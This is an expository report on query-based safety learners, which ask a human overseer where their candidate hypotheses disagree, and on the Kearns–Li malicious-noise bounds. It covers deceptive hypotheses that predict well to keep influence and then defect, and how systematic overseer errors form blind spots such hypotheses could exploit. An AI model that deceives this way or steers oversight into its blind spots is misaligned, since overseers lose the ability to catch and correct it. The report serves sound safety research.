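# Malicious-noise learning bounds and the steering of human queries into an overseer's blind spots

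## Learners that ask a human when their hypotheses disagree

In learning theory, a learner picks, from a set of candidate rules, one that fits the data it has seen. In some AI safety proposals, the learner instead keeps many candidate rules, acts alone where the plausible ones agree, and asks a human where they differ. Researchers have proved, for instance, that such learners' behaviour stays close to the human's while the questions become rare. The proofs usually assume that the human answers correctly, but people make some mistakes systematically, giving the same wrong answer to the same kind of question every time. The study of malicious noise, an older branch of learning theory, has established limits on how many adversarially chosen errors any learner can tolerate. No published theorem appears to settle whether one of the learner's own candidate rules could cause the questions to fall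 where the human is reliably wrong, or which guarantees hold if it can.

### Hypotheses, weights and queries

A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives an answer, or a probability for each possible answer, on every input. Before seeing any data, the learner assigns each hypothesis a *prior weight*, a positive number expressing its credence in that hypothesis. These weights sum to one. The learner then uses data to shift weight towards hypotheses that predicted well. The *plausible set* contains the hypotheses that still have enough weight to matter. The *overseer* is the human, or human process, that answers the learner's questions. A *disagreement query* is a question the learner asks the overseer because plausible hypotheses give different outputs.

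Take an assistant that handles expense claims, with an accountant as overseer. It has three hypotheses and meets four kinds of claim.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Taxi fare | Minibar bill | Train ticket | Invoice from unknown supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (correct) | 0.35 | pay | refuse | pay | refuse |
| H2 (mistaken) | 0.25 | pay | pay | pay | refuse |
| H3 (deceptive) | 0.40 | pay | refuse | pay | pay |

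All three hypotheses agree on the taxi and the train, so the assistant settles those claims without asking. The minibar bill and the invoice make up the *disagreement region*, the inputs on which at least two plausible hypotheses differ. The assistant asks about the minibar bill first, and the accountant's refusal rules out H2. It then asks about the invoice, and a second refusal rules out H3, leaving only H1, the correct rule. If the assistant had instead taken a weighted vote after ruling out H2, it would have wrongly paid the invoice, because H3 outweighs H1 by 0.40 to 0.35.

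H3 might simply be a rule with a harmful flaw, whereas a *deceptive hypothesis* predicts well in order to keep its influence, and departs from good behaviour when that serves its own goal. The literature also calls these malign or treacherous hypotheses, or mesa-optimizers. A hypothesis can have a goal because the hypotheses in these proposals are often arbitrary computer programs, and some programs work by searching for plans. One comment under Cohen's 2021 forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* imagines a program that simulates a civilisation whose members realise they are in a simulation, predict accurately as long as that keeps the program selected, and then defect. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) argues that any rich hypothesis space contains such programs, even if they fill only a small fraction of it.

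H3 and H1 have identical records up to the invoice, so past accuracy cannot distinguish them. But H3 must give a different output from H1 to do harm, and that difference triggers a query if H1 is still in the plausible set. Asking on disagreement is appealing because the learner only has to notice that two of its hypotheses disagree, without having to detect deception.

### The imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda

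*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents the most developed version. Its learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and this report calls that demonstrator the overseer. The environment never resets, so an early mistake can change everything that follows. Each of the learner's hypotheses is a model of the overseer that gives a probability for every available action after any history. At each step, the learner does the following.

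1. It updates the weights. Each model's prior weight gets multiplied by the probabilities the model gave to the actions the overseer chose in answer to earlier queries, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Actions the learner chose itself do not count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model stays in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more models, though never more than 1/α of them.
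3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. The minima usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability, θ, it asks the overseer to choose.

Suppose three top models give "pay" the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and so give "refuse" 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The minima are 0.6 for "pay" and 0.1 for "refuse", so the learner asks with the remaining probability, 0.3. In the table above, every probability is 0 or 1, so whenever the models disagree, both minima are zero and the learner is certain to ask.

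*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to use the minimum over the models rather than the average, which would be the standard Bayesian choice. A Bayesian average has to give some probability to actions the human would never take, because in a novel situation there is too little evidence to rule them out. An optimiser that only has to stay close to that average can then seek out those actions. With the minimum, a single model in the top set can block an action by giving it probability zero.

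The guarantee depends on the true model of the overseer staying in the top set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if this model has prior weight p, it stays there for all time with probability at least 1 − α/p. Setting α to a hundredth of p gives 99% confidence. Setting α too high is dangerous. With α = 0.5 in the expense example, the top set would contain only H3 at the start, because H1's weight of 0.35 is less than half of the 0.75 that H1 and H3 have together.

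Next comes the bound on querying. With |A| available actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/p + 12).

If the sum of the cubed query probabilities is finite, the query probability θ must tend to zero, but the learner need not stop asking questions. For example, if θ fell as one over the square root of the time step, the sum would converge, yet the learner would still ask about 2√T questions in the first T steps.

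The main theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the overseer were in charge throughout. While the true model is in the top set, the minimum in step 3 cannot exceed the true model's probability, so the learner, acting alone, takes an action no more often than the overseer would. Queries add at most θ times the overseer's probability, so an action is at most (1 + θ) times as likely as it would be under the overseer. The probability of a history of t steps is therefore at most its probability under the overseer multiplied by the product of those t factors. Each factor approaches one as θ shrinks over time. This part of the argument also requires the environment and the overseer to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Cohen and colleagues use the resulting inequality to bound the probability of any bad event. As the event's probability under the overseer goes to zero,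 so does the probability that it happens under the learner while the true model remains in the top set. Under the same condition, an event the overseer would never cause has probability exactly zero.

The bound is very loose for events that are merely rare. Rearranging the inequality reached in the proof, which the paper does not do, shows that the bound is non-trivial only when q is below exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)). With two actions, p = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, so even over a single step q would have to be below exp(−168,000). There is a further chance, up to 1% with these numbers, that the true model drops out of the top set.

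In practice, the learner can ask far fewer questions than the theorem's bound. The paper simulates a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models of the agent and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked about 487 questions per run on average, and no client left. The querying bound for that α exceeds 10⁴⁴ whatever the prior, so no one could have predicted this result from it. At one point the top models gave a certain recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the learner cautiously used the lowest.

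All of these results assume *realizability*, meaning that the true overseer is among the hypotheses and has positive prior weight. Cohen and colleagues name this as a main weakness, since a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They also say they have no general advice on estimating p, which is needed to set α. The method is also intractable as defined. The 2024 paper calls a workable approximation an open question. It expresses hesitation about substituting an ensemble of models where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

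### How many questions the learner must ask

If α shrinks in proportion to p, the querying bound grows as the fourth power of 1/p. Some of that growth may come from the proof technique, as Cohen suspected. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the 2021 post with a case in which about 1/p queries look unavoidable.

There are N hypotheses of equal weight, one of them true, and N decisions to make. On one decision, all N − 1 false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, N − 2 of the false hypotheses agree with the true one, and a single false hypothesis, a different one each time, rates the right action as catastrophic. The learner can't tell which decision is the dangerous one, because on every decision one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest, so it has to ask every time. An answer on an ordinary decision removes only one false hypothesis,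 while the answer on the dangerous decision removes all that remain. If the dangerous decision comes last, the learner has already asked N − 1 questions. The true hypothesis has prior weight p = 1/N, so the worst case takes about 1/p queries. A model of a human being needs a very long description, so a prior that favours short descriptions would give it a very small p.

Cohen accepted the case but doubted that it resembles real data. Most wrong models, he argued, are wrong in ordinary ways and fail early. If models holding half of the surviving weight mispredict each observation, the number of observations needed grows only with log(1/p). The slow, one-at-a-time phase begins only when the surviving rivals can all predict correctly but err deliberately, each at a different time. By then the true model's share of the weight should be far larger than p, because it depends on how the true model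 compares with the treacherous ones. Christiano granted that the logarithmic phase would last for a while, but objected that a theorem should not depend on an informal expectation.

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the thread, proposed a simpler rule that builds the comparison in. Answers are 0 or 1 and each hypothesis gives a definite answer. Let m be an upper limit on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses, and let p now stand for a known lower limit on the prior weight of the true one. The learner discards at the outset every hypothesis lighter than p. On each input it adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses behind each answer, and then:

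- if one answer leads the other by more than m, or has no opposition at all, it outputs that answer;
- otherwise it asks the overseer, and strikes out every hypothesis that the reply contradicts.

Removing all the malign hypotheses could change an answer's lead by at most the margin m, so an answer that leads by more than m would also have won among the benign hypotheses alone. Kosoy assumes that a learner using only benign hypotheses is safe, and says she would like a formal justification for this assumption. In the expense example, m is 0.40. "Refuse" leads by 0.50 on the minibar bill, so the learner refuses it without asking a human. On the invoice the lead is only 0.20, so the learner asks.

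Kosoy gives the query count as roughly log(1/m) + m/p, and a short argument yields a bound of this form. Let W be the total weight of the surviving hypotheses, which starts at no more than 1. The learner asks only when the weights of the two sides are within m of each other, so the heavier side weighs at most (W + m)/2. The overseer's reply removes one side, so at most that much weight survives. Each query therefore at least halves the excess of W over m, and after about log₂(1/m) queries W is at most 2m. Every surviving hypothesis weighs at least p, so at most 2m/p of them remain. Each further query removes at least one, because both answers had some support. The total is at most about log₂(1/m) + 2m/p queries.

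Christiano's case fits this formula. Nearly all the weight there is malign, m/p equals N − 1, and the learner asks the human about nearly every decision. The number of queries under Kosoy's rule depends on how probable the malign hypotheses are relative to the true one. The true hypothesis can therefore be extremely improbable in absolute terms without causing many queries, provided that the malign hypotheses together are not vastly more probable.

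Christiano agreed with this count for humans who always give the same answer to the same question. For humans whose answers vary at random, he expected something like (m/p)², because a treacherous model could then make small shifts in probability. But he also thought m/p might well be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰ questions) or more. When models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended model took a hundred bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one. Cohen's best guess was the opposite. A treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be shorter by itself. Christiano replied that a part is not always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and run it, so a compact reasoner might reconstruct a human whose direct description is much longer. Neither persuaded the other, and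 the thread contains no measurement of m/p. Christiano also said that an efficient system would probably run one hypothesis most of the time, and that keeping all the plausible rivals running could multiply the computation for each prediction by about m/p.

### The answer has to be right

These query counts and safety bounds assume the overseer's reply is correct, whatever the value of m/p. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's learner gives more weight to models that match the overseer's choices, so it secures resemblance to the overseer but not correctness where the overseer errs. Kosoy's rule permanently eliminates hypotheses, so one wrong reply can eliminate the true one. She listed among her assumptions that asking the user can never make safe behaviour unsafe, and added that this "can and should be questioned".

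Later work in the same line keeps a version of the assumption. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its forecast of future reward falls below a threshold. They prove that, with suitable settings, the agent's own optimising policy will never trigger a given simple kind of event before a mentor has. They point out that safety then depends on the mentors never causing the bad event.

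In the expense example, suppose the forged invoice fools the accountant, who says to pay it. The assistant then eliminates H1, the only hypothesis that was right about everything. It had already eliminated H2 because of the minibar bill, so only H3 remains in the plausible set. The assistant never asks again because no other hypothesis is left to disagree with H3.

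## The Kearns–Li limit on malicious errors

If one wrong reply can eliminate the correct hypothesis, the natural fix is to allow some contradictions and keep whichever hypothesis fits most of the data. How much error this learner can tolerate depends on the kind of error. In the 1980s, learning theorists worked out the answer for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses every error. They studied learners that receive examples without choosing the inputs, which is a simpler setting than one where the learner asks questions.

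### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant introduced *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning in 1984. A *concept* is a rule that answers yes or no to every input, and a *concept class* is a set of concepts. One concept in the class, the *target*, gives the correct answers. Inputs come independently from a fixed probability distribution μ, the *natural distribution*. The learner knows neither the target nor μ. It receives a sample of inputs with their correct answers and chooses a hypothesis. The hypothesis's error is the probability that it answers wrongly on a new input from μ.

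A PAC learner must produce a hypothesis with error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every target in the class and every distribution μ. Here ε is the *target accuracy* and δ is the chance of failure that the user will accept. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why both are needed. Some inputs are so rare that they may never appear in the sample, so the learner cannot guarantee zero error. The sample may also be unrepresentative by chance, so the learner cannot guarantee even a small error.

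Without errors in the data, a learner needs only a modest number of examples. Suppose there are a million hypotheses, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and the learner picks any hypothesis that fits the whole sample. A hypothesis with error of 0.1 or more fits a random example with probability at most 0.9, so it fits 175 random examples with probability at most 0.9¹⁷⁵, about one in a hundred million. Even with a million such hypotheses, the chance that any of them fits all 175 is below 1%.

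### Valiant's adversary

In 1985 Valiant extended the model to allow errors. Each time the learner requests an example, an adversary supplies it with probability η, the *malicious error rate*; otherwise the example is genuine. Valiant found algorithms that tolerated small values of η, and he raised the possibility that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates". Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved this in a 1988 conference paper and a 1993 journal article.

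*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power that knows the target, the distribution, the error rate η (written β in the paper) and the learner's current internal state. For convenience, Kearns and Li also assume that the adversary cannot foresee the learner's future coin flips or future genuine examples. They add that their results hold without this assumption, and dropping it gives a model where the adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the sample arbitrarily. The learner knows an upper limit on η but cannot tell which examples are bad.

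In Kearns and Li's model, malicious errors can come from sources without hostile intent, such as an occasionally faulty teacher training an expert system or hardware that fails in bursts. Valiant's model already required learners to succeed under any distribution of inputs, so Kearns and Li thought it inconsistent to assume that errors take a convenient form.

The adversary may replace the whole example, including the input. In the expense-claims case, it could discard a taxi fare and substitute an invented invoice marked "pay". If it could change only the answer, it would have to work with whatever claim came up. This difference matters because learning remains possible at error rates close to one half when errors occur at random and affect only the answers.

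### Two worlds that produce the same data

Kearns and Li prove in Theorem 1 that, for nearly every concept class, no learner can tolerate a malicious error rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, however much computing power or data it has and however rich its set of hypotheses. They use what they call the *method of induced distributions*, constructing two situations with different targets and giving the adversary a strategy in each so that the learner's data look the same in both.

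Suppose an office follows one of two rules. Under c₁ it pays every claim that has a receipt, and under c₂ it pays every claim that has a manager's signature. There are four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Receipt | Signature | Correct under c₁ | Correct under c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | yes | no | pay | refuse |
| v | yes | yes | pay | pay |
| w | no | yes | refuse | pay |
| x | no | no | refuse | refuse |

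Kearns and Li call a concept class *distinct* if it contains two concepts and four inputs with this pattern of answers. Every class they study is distinct. Classes that are not distinct are nearly trivial, such as one containing only a rule and its exact opposite. In that class, every genuine example fits only the true rule, so choosing the rule that fits more examples works at any error rate below one half.

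In their version of the PAC model, the learner has two sources of examples, one of claims that the office should pay and one of claims that it should refuse. The hypothesis must have error below ε on each. The proof chooses the natural distributions as follows.

- Claim v makes up a share 1 − ε of the payable claims, and claim x makes up a share 1 − ε of the refusable ones, whichever rule is correct.
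- If c₁ is correct, the remaining payable claims are all u, and the remaining refusable claims are all w.
- If c₂ is correct, the remaining payable claims are all w, and the remaining refusable claims are all u.

Each kind of claim therefore makes up at least ε of its source (for ε up to one half), so a hypothesis that gets any of the four wrong has too much error. An acceptable hypothesis must pay u if c₁ is correct and refuse u if c₂ is correct, so no hypothesis is acceptable in both cases.

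Whenever it has the chance, the adversary plants claims that would be genuine under the other rule. If c₁ is correct, it puts w among the payable claims and u among the refusable ones, and if c₂ is correct, it does the reverse. The learner then sees each claim with these probabilities.

| Source | Claim | If c₁ is correct | If c₂ is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payable | u | (1 − η)ε, genuine | η, planted |
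| Payable | v | (1 − η)(1 − ε), genuine | (1 − η)(1 − ε), genuine |
| Payable | w | η, planted | (1 − η)ε, genuine |
| Refusable | u | η, planted | (1 − η)ε, genuine |
| Refusable | w | (1 − η)ε, genuine | η, planted |
| Refusable | x | (1 − η)(1 − ε), genuine | (1 − η)(1 − ε), genuine |

The last two columns contain the same probabilities if (1 − η)ε = η, that is, if η = ε/(1 + ε). At that rate, the learner's data have the same distribution whichever rule is correct, however many examples it sees, and so does its hypothesis. Since no hypothesis is acceptable under both rules, the learner's probabilities of success under c₁ and under c₂ add up to at most one. It therefore fails at least half the time under at least one of the rules, which is no better than choosing between c₁ and c₂ by coin toss.

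If η is above ε/(1 + ε), the adversary flips a biased coin each time it has the chance to plant a claim, to decide whether to plant it or pass on a genuine example. The bias is chosen to lower the effective rate to exactly ε/(1 + ε), which completes the proof.

For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.0909. Out of 1,100 requests for a payable claim, the learner receives on average 900 claims with both receipt and signature, 100 with only a receipt and 100 with only a signature. One of the two groups of 100 is planted, and the learner cannot tell which from the data. Requests for a refusable claim return 900 claims with neither, plus the same two groups of 100, and the learner again cannot tell which group is planted.

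Many later presentations use a single source that supplies inputs with their answers. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves the theorem for this version with only two inputs. The two concepts agree on one input, which has probability 1 − ε, and disagree on the other, which has probability ε. The adversary always supplies the disputed input with the wrong answer. Out of 1,100 examples with ε = 0.1, about 900 contain the undisputed input, 100 give the correct answer on the disputed one, and 100 give the wrong answer. The natural distribution of inputs is the same whichever concept is correct, so even a learner that knew μ, η and the adversary's strategy would have to guess.

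The single-source version also shows why replacing inputs is so effective. Only one example in eleven is bad, but the adversary places all the bad examples on an input that makes up a tenth of the natural distribution, so half of the answers there are wrong. An adversary that could only change answers couldn't choose which inputs its bad examples fell on. About nine in every hundred answers on the disputed input would then be wrong, and the learner could follow the majority. To plant its examples, the adversary only has to know the truth and repeat one wrong example, without using its computing power or its view of the learner's internal state.

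Kearns and Li summarise the theorem as saying that a learner aiming for 90% accuracy must face less than about 10% error in its examples. Greater accuracy requires cleaner data, so an ε of 0.01 needs a malicious error rate below 0.0099, and an ε of 0.001 needs a rate below 0.000999. The formula also limits the accuracy possible at a given rate. If 5% of the examples are malicious, no learner can guarantee an error at or below 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, however many examples it collects.

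### Learning below the limit

At error rates η below ε/4, the learner can use a simple method: draw a large sample and pick the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples. The target disagrees only with planted examples, which on average make up less than ε/4 of the sample. A hypothesis with error ε or more disagrees with at least a fraction ε of the genuine examples. Even if it fits every planted example, it disagrees with at least (1 − η)ε of the whole sample, which is more than 3ε/4. In a large enough sample, the target's disagreement rate is therefore below ε/2, and the rate of every hypothesis with error ε or more is above ε/2.

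Kearns and Li prove that (24/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples from each source are enough, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 4,600 from each source, compared with 175 in total when there are no errors, although some of the increase comes from generous constants in the proof. For finite classes, the highest tolerable rate therefore lies between ε/4 and ε/(1 + ε), or between 2.5% and 9.1% at ε = 0.1.

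Finding the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation, since the simplest method is to try every one. Monomials are rules that require certain features to be present and others absent. Kearns and Li show that if the learner's hypothesis must itself be a monomial, an efficient algorithm for learning monomials that approaches the limit would also give better approximations for *set cover*, a standard hard problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible.

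Some classes, such as symmetric functions, avoid the difficulty. A symmetric function depends only on how many of n yes-or-no features are present. The learner can group the examples by that number and predict the majority label in each group. Kearns and Li prove that this fast method tolerates a malicious error rate of ε/8.

Kearns and Li also describe a general way to make an ordinary learning algorithm tolerate some malicious errors. Suppose the algorithm needs s error-free examples to reach accuracy ε/8 half the time. The learner runs it many times on new data, so that at least one run is likely to contain no errors, then tests the resulting hypotheses on further examples and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest. This works at error rates up to roughly ln(s)/s. With s = 1,000, the rate is about 0.7%, and about one run in a thousand is free of errors. Servedio reports that researchers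 have done better for some rules under restricted distributions, but that improving on ln(s)/s for arbitrary distributions seems quite challenging.

A learner that sees only positive or only negative examples can tolerate a much lower error rate. Suppose there are 20 kinds of claim and 20 candidate rules, each of which refuses a different kind and pays the rest. The learner sees only payable claims. The 19 payable kinds together make up a share ε of them, in equal parts, and the rest are claims that every candidate would pay. The adversary adds the refusable kind at the same frequency as each of the other 19. The learner then sees all 20 kinds equally often and cannot tell which one to refuse. With ε = 0.1, this requires an error rate of about 0.5%. Kearns and Li prove a general version, which in this case applies if the learner must succeed more than 95% of the time. They also show that,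 for symmetric functions, learning from both positive and negative examples raises the tolerable rate by a factor proportional to n.

### The cost of approaching the limit

Between ε/4 and ε/(1 + ε), the main question is how much data the learner needs. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues answered it in a 1999 article, part of which had appeared earlier as *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. Let Δ be the distance between the actual error rate and the limit, so that η = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ. They prove that any learner needs a number of examples of order

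ε/Δ² + d/Δ,

where d is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension* of the concept class. This is a measure of the richness of the class, defined as the largest number of inputs on which its concepts can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The office example shows where the first term comes from. At η = 0.09, just under the limit of 0.0909, a million requests for payable claims yield on average 91,000 genuine claims of the disputed kind and 90,000 planted ones. The difference of 1,000 is more than twice the typical random fluctuation of about 425, so the learner can usually tell which group is genuine. With 100,000 requests, the expected difference is only 100 and the fluctuation is about 135, so the learner is close to guessing. In general, with m examples, the expected difference is proportional to mΔ and the fluctuation to √(mε), so the difference stands out only when m is well above ε/Δ².

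For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 1,800 examples at an error rate of 0.08 and more than seventy times as many, about 132,000, at 0.09.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that their lower bound is close to the best possible in general. For the class of all subsets of d elements, they give an algorithm that needs only about that many examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Picking the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements, the method behind the ε/4 result, can need more examples near the limit. In the worst case it needs at least dε/Δ² examples, which is about 1.2 million at an error rate of 0.09 with the same ε and d. The excess over the lower bound grows with the richness of the class.

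### Where 2ε/(1 + 2ε) comes from

Some texts give a limit about twice as high. Servedio, for example, credits Kearns and Li with showing that no learner can reach error below ε if the malicious error rate exceeds 2ε/(1 + 2ε). This is true, because any such rate also exceeds ε/(1 + ε), but it is weaker than Kearns and Li's Theorem 1. The higher figure is the correct limit for learners that may output a *randomised hypothesis*, which can flip a coin each time it answers.

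In the single-source version with ε = 0.1, suppose the hypothesis answers correctly on the undisputed input and flips a fair coin each time it receives the disputed one. The disputed input has probability 0.1 and the coin is wrong half the time, so the error is 0.05 whichever concept is correct. The learner therefore succeeds without determining which concept is correct. If it instead flipped a coin once, during training, to choose between the two concepts, its error would be either 0 or 0.1, and it would fail half the time.

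For the proof to cover randomized hypotheses, the disputed input must have probability 2ε. If a hypothesis answers "pay" on that input with probability r, its error is 2ε(1 − r) when "pay" is correct and 2εr when "refuse" is correct. These errors sum to 2ε, so at least one is ε or more. The data have the same distribution in both cases when (1 − η) × 2ε = η, which gives η = 2ε/(1 + 2ε). For ε = 0.1, η is one sixth, or about 0.167.

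Kearns and Li's proof of Theorem 1 does not extend to randomised hypotheses, as the coin-flipping hypothesis shows, although they remark in their definitions that all their results also hold for such hypotheses. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1999) give 2ε/(1 + 2ε) as the limit for randomised hypotheses.

A deterministic hypothesis can sometimes split the error in the same way. If there are many disputed inputs and each is rare, a learner that may output any rule can follow c₁ on inputs that carry half of the disputed probability and c₂ on the rest. Theorem 1 rules this out by concentrating the disputed probability on single inputs, which is allowed because a PAC learner must succeed under every distribution.

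### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem depends on the distribution being unrestricted. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) describes ε/(1 + ε) as the limit in that case. It reaches a constant tolerable rate for halfspaces, which are rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. Such results depend on assumptions that exclude distributions like those in the proof. Without such assumptions, even a learner that knows μ exactly can fail, as in Diochnos's version.

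The model also gives each request the same chance η of going to the adversary, whatever input was about to appear and whatever the learner has done so far. Diochnos uses this to distinguish noise from *poisoning*, in which an adversary has a budget and picks which examples to attack. For the ε/4 result, the timing of the errors matters less than their total share, because the argument depends only on how many examples each hypothesis contradicts. A learner that uses this result needs some assurance that the share of bad examples in its data stays below ε/4.

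The remaining examples come from μ, the distribution used to measure the learner's error. Kearns and Li stress that the learner does not have to predict the corrupted source. In the single-source example, the disputed input makes up about 18% of the examples the learner sees but has a probability of only 10% under μ. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) also measures error under the original distribution. A learner that asks an overseer only when its hypotheses disagree does not sample from μ, so the share of wrong answers in its data can differ from the share of natural inputs on which the overseer is wrong.

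## Random errors, malicious errors and errors an overseer repeats

Noise models in learning theory differ in how the bad examples arise and in whether the inputs change along with the answers. If an accountant misreads claims at random, an assistant that asks again will probably get the right answer, but asking again doesn't help when the accountant can't recognise a good forgery and so approves the forged invoice every time. Kearns and Li's adversary, who replaces both inputs and answers, matches neither accountant.

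### From random to nasty noise

Under *random classification noise*, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, the inputs come from μ and each correct answer flips independently with the same probability η. A hypothesis with true error e disagrees with a noisy example with probability

(1 − e)η + e(1 − η) = η + e(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has e = 0, so it still has the lowest disagreement rate whenever η is below one half. With η = 0.4, it disagrees with 40% of the examples, while a hypothesis with error 0.1 disagrees with 42%. The learner needs a lot of data to detect a gap this small, but the gap disappears only at η = 0.5, where each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong.

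Efficient learners can often cope with this noise too, as Kearns showed in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. His method applies to learners that work only from estimated probabilities, such as the share q of hotel bills that the office should pay, rather than from individual examples. Random noise turns q into η + q(1 − 2η), so a learner that knows η can solve for q.

*Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) lists several harder kinds of label noise. Under *Massart noise*, the chance that a label is flipped may vary between inputs but stays below a fixed limit under one half, so most answers to any question are still correct. Under *Tsybakov noise*, that chance may come arbitrarily close to one half on some inputs.

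*Adversarial label noise* has no such restriction. The inputs still follow μ, but an adversary decides how often the answer to each input is wrong, as long as wrong answers have total probability at most η. Suppose two rules disagree only on one kind of claim, which has probability 0.1. If η = 0.05, the adversary can make half the answers on that claim wrong, and the data then look the same whichever rule is correct. A learner that must choose one answer risks an error of 0.1, twice the noise rate.

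Under malicious noise, the adversary may replace only examples selected at random. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced *nasty noise* in 2002, which lets the adversary see the whole clean sample and then choose which examples to replace. In Shen's definition, the adversary corrupts exactly a fraction η of the examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* instead draws the number of corrupted examples from a binomial distribution with success probability η. It also defines *strong malicious noise*, an intermediate model in which the adversary sees the whole sample but may still replace only randomly selected examples.

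A nasty adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, so it can remove inconvenient evidence. Suppose a sample has 1,000 claims, 100 of them of the disputed kind, and η = 0.05. A malicious adversary controls about 50 random positions, of which only about five held disputed claims. If it fills all 50 with false answers to disputed claims, the learner sees about 95 genuine disputed claims and 50 planted ones, so the majority is still right. A nasty adversary can change the answers on 50 of the 100 disputed claims, which leaves the learner with a tie.

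The table gives the smallest error a learner can guarantee with unlimited data and computing time, if its hypothesis answers deterministically.

| Noise model | What decides which examples go wrong | What changes | Smallest guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | Chance, at one rate | Answer | As small as desired if η < ½ |
| Massart | Chance, at a rate that varies by input | Answer | As small as desired |
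| Adversarial label | Adversary, input by input | Answer | 2η |
| Malicious | Chance, at one rate | Input and answer | η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty | Adversary, after seeing the sample | Input and answer | 2η |

The last two figures are established limits for all but trivial concept classes. The figure for adversarial label noise follows from the example above and a short argument. The correct rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the data, and so does the hypothesis that best fits the data, so the two differ on at most 2η of inputs.

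### When nasty noise is harder for efficient learners

With unlimited computing time, nasty noise at most roughly doubles the error compared with malicious noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* shows that whether this also holds for polynomial-time learners depends on whether they must succeed under every distribution of inputs.

If a learner must work under every distribution of inputs, malicious noise and nasty noise are nearly equivalent. The paper proves that if an efficient learner reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at the same rate, with error at most 1.01(ε(1 − η) + η). For η = 0.05 and ε = 0.06, that bound is about 0.108. The proof treats the nasty adversary as removing some genuine examples and adding bad ones. Removing examples has the same effect as changing the distribution of inputs, which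 the original learner can already handle.

If the learner only has to succeed under one fixed distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large, assuming that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography. For any ratio r, there is a concept class that an efficient learner can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient learner reaches 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r.

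In this construction, some inputs reveal a coded secret, and the learner needs the secret to predict the answers on the other inputs. A malicious adversary can add examples that give the wrong value for a piece of the code, but the genuine examples remain, so the learner detects the contradiction, treats that piece as missing and reconstructs the secret from the rest. A nasty adversary changes the genuine examples themselves, so the learner finds no contradiction. The code is mostly 0s, so the adversary can make every secret look the same by changing the few 1s to 0s.

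The gap shrinks for learners that ignore contradictions, treating a "pay" and a "refuse" on the same input as cancelling out. An efficient learner of this type that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. A malicious adversary needs two examples to reproduce one nasty replacement, one to cancel the genuine example and one to plant its own. The paper also proves that the factor of two is unavoidable, again assuming one-way functions exist.

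A learner can therefore use contradictory answers to find where its data are unreliable. This doesn't work when an overseer always makes the same mistake on the same input, because the overseer's answers never contradict each other.

### The overseer's blind spot

The overseer's *blind spot*, B, is the set of inputs on which the overseer gives the same wrong answer each time, and b is the probability of B under μ. If forged invoices make up 2% of claims and the accountant approves all of them, b is 0.02. These errors affect only the answers, and repeating a question doesn't correct them. For a learner that draws its questions from μ, they amount to adversarial label noise at rate b, with every answer wrong inside B and none wrong outside it. This worst-case model applies even if nobody intends the errors.

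Repeating a question works well against independent errors. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a model by Sakakibara in which each reply has its own chance of being wrong, so a learner can repeat each question until the majority is reliable. If each reply is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. Repetition doesn't help inside the overseer's blind spot, because all five replies are wrong there.

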